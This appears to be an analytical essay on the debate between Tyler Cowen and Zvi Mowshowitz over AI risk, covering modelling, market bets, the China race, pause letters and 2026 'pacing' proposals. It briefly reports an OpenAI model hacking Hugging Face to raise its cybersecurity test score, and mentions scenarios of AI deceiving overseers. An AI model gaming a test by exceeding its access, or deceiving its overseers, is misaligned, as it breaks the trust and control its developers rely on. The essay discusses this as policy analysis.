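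- **A toy model.** One reader built a simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. Cowen's reaction, as the reader reported it, was that it was cool but not actual evidence. He was right, since a simulation like this can only show what follows from its assumptions.
- **Carlsmith's report.** Another reader suggested it but doubted Cowen would like it, and also doubted that a chain of steps was the right way to describe AI risk. The format matters for Mowshowitz. If someone gives each of his five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole chain has a chance of only 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. He can reply that there are several routes to disaster, but then a model would have to include them all.
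- **A refusal.** A third reader thought any model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase is Hayek's, which makes it an awkward objection for Cowen, who had told the worried to listen to their inner Hayekian.

In another reply, posted under *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, a reader imagines going back 10 million years and asking for a tested mathematical model of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants might pose to those of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth would win a fight. There was no trend to extrapolate, so anyone worried about the sloths would have had to speculate that chimpanzees' descendants would invent weapons. The example shows that a real danger can be impossible to model in advance, but not that AI is such a danger, because people could defend any far-fetched fear the same way.

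A more constructive reader offered $300 for a model of self-improvement that would show whether AI research is more like the computer game Factorio or a compiler. In Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their numbers grow exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which turns code into a program that a computer can run, can also produce a faster version of itself, but the gains soon run out. The reader also usefully required that the model not predict that a self-improving AI should have taken over in 1982. Such a model would help to judge the narrow scenarios, but it would help less with the robust argument, which does not require AI to improve itself.

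Mowshowitz never produced a model. In his newsletter that April, he agreed that people worried about AI owed others a standard explanation at every level of difficulty, and called the reasons for not having one excuses. He said he would love to provide models and cost-benefit analyses too, but had "no idea how to usefully satisfy such requests" for existential risks. He also objected to Cowen treating the lack of a model as a reason not to take the risk seriously.

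His later post *The Crux List* helps explain the difficulty. It lists questions that could change someone's estimate of the risk, and he says they can't be reduced to a few central ones. Anyone building a model would have to answer each one, and the result would mostly reflect those answers. But if so many open questions could change a reasonable person's estimate, the five premises are less secure than he makes them sound, which counts against his claim that the conclusion is robust.

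More formal and peer-reviewed work has appeared since. Ngo's paper was published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. That year the economist Charles Jones published *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights*, which models a society that can grow much faster if it accepts a yearly chance of extinction. In one version, people accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction overall, but they accept only a few per cent if extra wealth loses its value to them more quickly. Legal scholars have used game theory to argue that people and misaligned AI would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking even though both would be better off at peace.

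None of these would fully satisfy Cowen. Ngo's paper is refereed but does not calculate a probability. Jones chooses the yearly risk as an input, and the game theory assumes AI that already has conflicting goals. The models can help work out what to do about a given risk, but estimates of the risk's size still come from arguments like Mowshowitz's.

### Should the worried bet against the market?

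Cowen also tests people who say they expect catastrophe by looking at their investments. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he rejected the common answer that nobody can profit from the end of the world. He argued that markets should fall as signs of trouble appear, so someone who bet on this could collect before the end and spend the money on reducing suffering. At a conference in Berkeley, several worried people had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because AGI would deceive everyone. Cowen replied that they were predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would persuade any more investors. He took this as a sign of a weak argument.

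But an investor can believe AI is dangerous and still expect it to make a lot of money first. Growing worry might then show up in laws and opinion polls while share prices keep rising. The bet is also hard to make. One writer who took the challenge seriously looked for insurance against a disaster 4 to 20 years away and found nothing suitable. A fund that gains when markets become turbulent had lost about 90% of its value in five years, and even the Covid crash only brought it back to its value three and a half years earlier.

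The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the science writer Tom Chivers said he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggested that Chivers could combine the two views by keeping his shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a set price. If that price is far below today's, the options are cheap and pay out only in a crash. Cowen thought most bad scenarios included a period of great alarm when the owner could cash in. He suspected that worried people did not buy the options because, deep down, they did not think AI would turn out so badly.

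Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, took up the challenge in September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). He reports that people worried about AI have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommended options that pay out if the whole market soars. He explains that they believe AI will transform the economy and that the transformation carries a real chance of extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor, and its opposite is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that worried people and optimists invest so similarly, and he did not expect his answer to satisfy Cowen.

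Cowen's options would be compatible with that answer, because a person can expect a boom and still insure against a crash. But the insurance is worth buying only if a crash is more likely than the options' price implies and comes while money is still useful. In Mowshowitz's narrow scenarios, there is no warning, because the AI wins before anyone notices. In a gradual loss of control, companies run by AI could make record profits while people lose their influence. Someone could therefore think catastrophe quite likely and sensibly decline the bet. Cowen's test is fairer to people who expect accidents and public alarm well before any final disaster, since they have a reason to buy the options he recommends.

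## Should AI development go ahead anyway?

Someone can think AI is quite likely to end in catastrophe and still want to build it, if they think the alternatives are worse. Cowen's essay on Marginal Revolution gives three reasons for going ahead that do not depend on the risk being small, and Mowshowitz answers all three. Cowen argues that stasis will end whatever Americans do, that China will build the technology if Americans wait and no agreement can prevent it, and that a confident civilisation does not turn away from more intelligence.

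### Repairing the plane before boarding

A critic had asked Cowen whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. Mowshowitz says he would refuse even if he were 90% confident that it could. If someone told him he would have to fly eventually, he would agree and start work on a better plane, and if everyone on Earth would one day have to board, he would work on aircraft safety.

This is a good answer to the claim that stasis must end. Even if AI is certain to arrive, people may be able to affect when it arrives and how safe it is by then. But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to make the plane safer. If engineers learn mainly by building and flying more advanced models, as Cowen suggested in his answer to Alexander, a long delay might achieve little.

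The economic loss from waiting also matters, and some of Cowen's own forecasts suggest it would be modest. According to a description of one of his talks, which the blog New Savanna copied in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2% to 2.5%. At those rates, a one-year delay would leave the economy about half a per cent smaller than without the delay. But the same description calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, so Cowen may put the loss higher.

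Mowshowitz made a similar point in August 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Pick Your Poison*. He thinks that if someone in 2020 had offered you a much lower risk of catastrophe in exchange for using AI models three months behind the best, you would have accepted at once, because you would get the same future three months later. In his view, the delay would be a great loss only if progress were so explosive that every increment mattered enormously, and progress that explosive is the main reason to worry about AI.

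This overlooks the people who would die during those three months of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Amodei still argues for slowing down.

### Would waiting hand AI to China?

Cowen's evidence against an agreement is that governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Mowshowitz mocks the conclusion as a contest over "which monkey gets the banana first". He says people had been warning about this kind of race for decades. If each country assumes the other will never make a deal, both have a reason to hurry and cut corners, even if they would prefer to go slowly. He also doubts that China could make real progress in AI on its own, rather than imitate others.

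Alexander drew a useful comparison with climate change. China may keep burning coal, and American security officials may care more about beating China than about the climate, but that's no reason to give up on limiting warming. People build support for action and may get quite a lot done. Mowshowitz added that the world had been lucky with the climate because solar and wind power turned out to compete well on price. He hoped that safe AI might be competitive too, but he did not assume it would be.

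The climate analogy is a good argument against fatalism, though it may make acting alone look more effective than it is. If one country cuts its emissions, warming falls a little whatever other countries do. But if a single dangerous AI system is enough to cause disaster, one country's restraint may achieve nothing once a rival builds that system.

### A forced gamble still has odds

Mowshowitz considers the possibility that Cowen is right about China. He supposes, without endorsing the numbers, that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. If those numbers were right and there was no third option, he says, America might have to do "the most dangerous thing that has ever been done". But he argues that it should do so knowing the odds, and not treat a 50% risk as "undefined and therefore almost zero".

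A simple example shows how much Cowen's premise can change the decision. The values are only illustrative. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 if it succeeds and −10 if it ends in ruin, and the chance of ruin is *p*. Its expected value, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*.

If waiting keeps things as they are and is worth 0, going ahead is better when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Cowen denies that things can stay as they are. If waiting is therefore worth −1, the limit on *p* rises to 2/11, or about 18%. The table shows how the limit changes if ruin is much worse than −10, as it would be for someone who counts the future generations who would never live.

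| Value of waiting | Highest acceptable risk if ruin is worth −10 | Highest acceptable risk if ruin is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 9% | about 0.1% |
| −1 | about 18% | about 0.2% |

Cowen's premise doubles the acceptable risk in both columns, but the risk still matters. At Alexander's estimate of 33%, going ahead is worth about −2.6 if ruin is worth −10, which is still worse than waiting. Each percentage point taken off the risk adds 0.11 to the value of going ahead, so if repairing the plane causes a delay that subtracts 0.05, the repair is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just under half a point.

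Cowen might object that nobody knows *p*. One rule for such cases is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −10 if we go ahead and −1 if we wait, so this rule favours waiting, however unlikely ruin might be. Few people would want to follow it, since it would have ruled out many useful inventions, but it shows that radical uncertainty does not automatically favour going ahead.

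If the argument about China is right, waiting could also end in ruin, so the worst-case rule no longer favours it. With Mowshowitz's numbers, an American AGI is worth −4.5 and a Chinese one −7.25, so building first is better, though both are terrible. Suppose America could wait and seek an agreement worth 0, knowing that China would build AGI if the talks failed. Waiting would be better if the chance of agreement were above about 38%. The case for building first therefore depends heavily on Cowen's claim that no agreement is possible.

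### Confidence and the dial of progress

Cowen asks what kind of civilisation lacks the self-confidence to face "a big dose of more intelligence", and wonders whether such a society might perish with or without AI. Mowshowitz replies that it is "the kind of civilization that wants to survive". He does not want a society so confident that it would commit suicide to avoid looking timid. He would gladly make all people, or all children, more intelligent, but he opposes creating alien minds that nobody knows how to control.

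Cowen treats intelligence as something a society can have more of, like energy. Mowshowitz expects the new intelligence to belong to systems with their own aims, so asking whether people are brave enough to accept it assumes that it will work for them. Cowen makes a better point when he argues that a society that gets used to refusing new things may lose the ability to solve its problems, a worry Mowshowitz shares.

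In *The Dial of Progress*, published in June 2023, Mowshowitz suggested why people who share his enthusiasm for technology so often resist any restraint on AI. They may imagine society as having a single dial that every political fight turns towards progress or away from it, and think the dial is already much too low. Any restriction on AI would turn it lower still, so the details of the restriction hardly matter to them. Mowshowitz also thinks the dial is too low, but he wants to decide about AI separately. His theory is about people's motives, so it cannot show that their objections are wrong. It does fit one of Cowen's objections to a pause, that politicians would not let it end.

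### The letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Cowen replied on 3 April in a Bloomberg column, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (Cowen, 2023). He argued that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage national security and drive talent out of innovative companies, while achieving very little. He also asked what proof would allow work to resume, and feared that the pause would last indefinitely.

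Cowen's game-theory objection was about how others would respond to a pause. If America paused, allies such as Israel and Japan might build their own models, which would spread the technology to more countries. *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), an extract Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution, argues that a pause could also hurt small companies and protect established ones. One of those small companies might be working on better safety methods or a cure for cancer. He joked that the letter's supporters could have made a stronger case with another six months.

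Mowshowitz thought Cowen had misread the proposed pause. At most three or four companies could train anything more powerful than GPT-4 within six months, so a small company working on cancer could carry on as before. In *On the FLI Open Letter*, Mowshowitz added that leading companies could keep collecting data and improving their existing models. He expected the pause to slow progress very little.

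Mowshowitz thought its value lay in showing that competitors could cooperate at all. He argued that coordination has to begin while it still seems too early, because it will be too late by the time the need is clear. He also thought training was the best place to start, since a large training run is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on a finished model once it is public. He compared Cowen's demand for a complete plan to opposing a ceasefire until both sides have settled their future trade agreements. He also objected that Cowen's game theory seemed to imply that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can never cooperate.

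Mowshowitz is right about the small companies. He is less convincing when he says that nobody was suggesting political enforcement, because the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree to pause quickly. Cowen also had reason to worry about how the pause would end. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, complained that its burden of proof for new systems came close to a ban, and that it mixed fears about jobs and propaganda with the fear of losing control.

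### Aschenbrenner's middle course

Aschenbrenner accepted Cowen's premise about China but drew a different conclusion. He expected AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever made, so he thought America had to build it first. He also thought America had to be sure of controlling AGI, just as it needs reliable control of its nuclear weapons. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, which he called "still scary high".

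Aschenbrenner based his proposal on the response to Covid. Governments had better options than permanent lockdown or letting the virus spread, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop vaccines quickly, made choosing between the two less painful. He wanted a similar effort for alignment, with billions of dollars and the best researchers. Meanwhile, independent auditors would test powerful new models. If a model could do catastrophic damage and failed its safety checks, the developer would not release it.

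Aschenbrenner opposed a six-month pause because he thought it would gain much less than six months. He expected companies to spend the time preparing larger training runs, and he thought alignment research was going too badly to make much use of it. In the earlier example, this means the delay would have a downside but would hardly lower *p*. He also worried about raising a false alarm over models that were not yet dangerous, since people might be able to slow AI down only once. He was open to a later pause if auditors found credible evidence of an imminent threat.

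He gave a stronger reason than Cowen's for doubting international agreements. In the 1980s America and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. But AI was improving so fast that a rogue developer could soon overtake the leaders if they stopped. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect secret training, which makes Mowshowitz's point about large training runs important.

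The weakness of Aschenbrenner's plan is that it restricts releases. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, Mowshowitz argued that delaying public releases might not slow frontier development at all, and could even widen the gap between what companies use internally and what everyone else can see. He most fears one model helping to train the next, with the cycle shrinking from a month to a week. He would limit training runs and the computing power that companies can use on unreleased models.

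### Racing and restraint in 2026

Cowen has not changed his mind. When a friend asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered "Not much" in The Free Press. He accepted that major AI companies might go bankrupt, but pointed out that the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash. He was not especially troubled that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund that Aschenbrenner founded, had lost $35 billion within two weeks in July.

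By then many people building AI wanted to be able to slow it down. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) and quoted a rough count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

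The statement came shortly after an OpenAI model had hacked the company Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed in a reply that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. Sloan (2026) reports in *Pacing consensus* that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

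Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that in August OpenAI also decided its model Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI locked the model down and took some extra precautions. This is evidence that a company can restrain itself despite fierce competition. It is weaker evidence that the race can slow, because OpenAI did not want an extended pause and Altman still intended to push for Astra's release soon.

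None of this amounts to stasis, which Cowen rightly said nobody could have. One supporter of pacing compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. In August, Mowshowitz did not think a full pause was justified, though he said that could quickly change. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said he would move towards supporting one if AI began automating AI research on a large scale, or if it created a biological or cyber threat that better defences could not contain. He suggested first letting companies make safety agreements without breaking competition law, then opening similar channels to China.

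Geoffrey Irving, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that if continuing is dangerous enough, each company does best to stop even if the others go on, and that when one stops, it becomes easier for the others to stop too. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

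Cowen's 2023 warning that even a voluntary pause would lead Congress to get involved has some support. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders cited the employees' statement, called it a request for a "pause button", and demanded that companies stop development immediately or face action in the Senate. Mowshowitz said that "none of these decisions are good". He acknowledges that anyone able to control the pace of AI would hold a great deal of power, but he also fears the alternative, in which competition determines what happens and nobody is in control.

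The evidence on China is also mixed. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have released capable models that anyone can download, so Mowshowitz's 2023 doubts about Chinese progress now look too dismissive. Their success doesn't settle whether China could lead, because a country can stay close behind the leader by imitating it, and might slow down if the leader did.

A small lead limits what America can safely do alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and uses almost all of its lead for safety work. The pause could last nearly two years if the lead were two years, but with a three-month lead, a pause of three months or more would need China's cooperation. By September China was calling the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The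 Frontier'* (2026).
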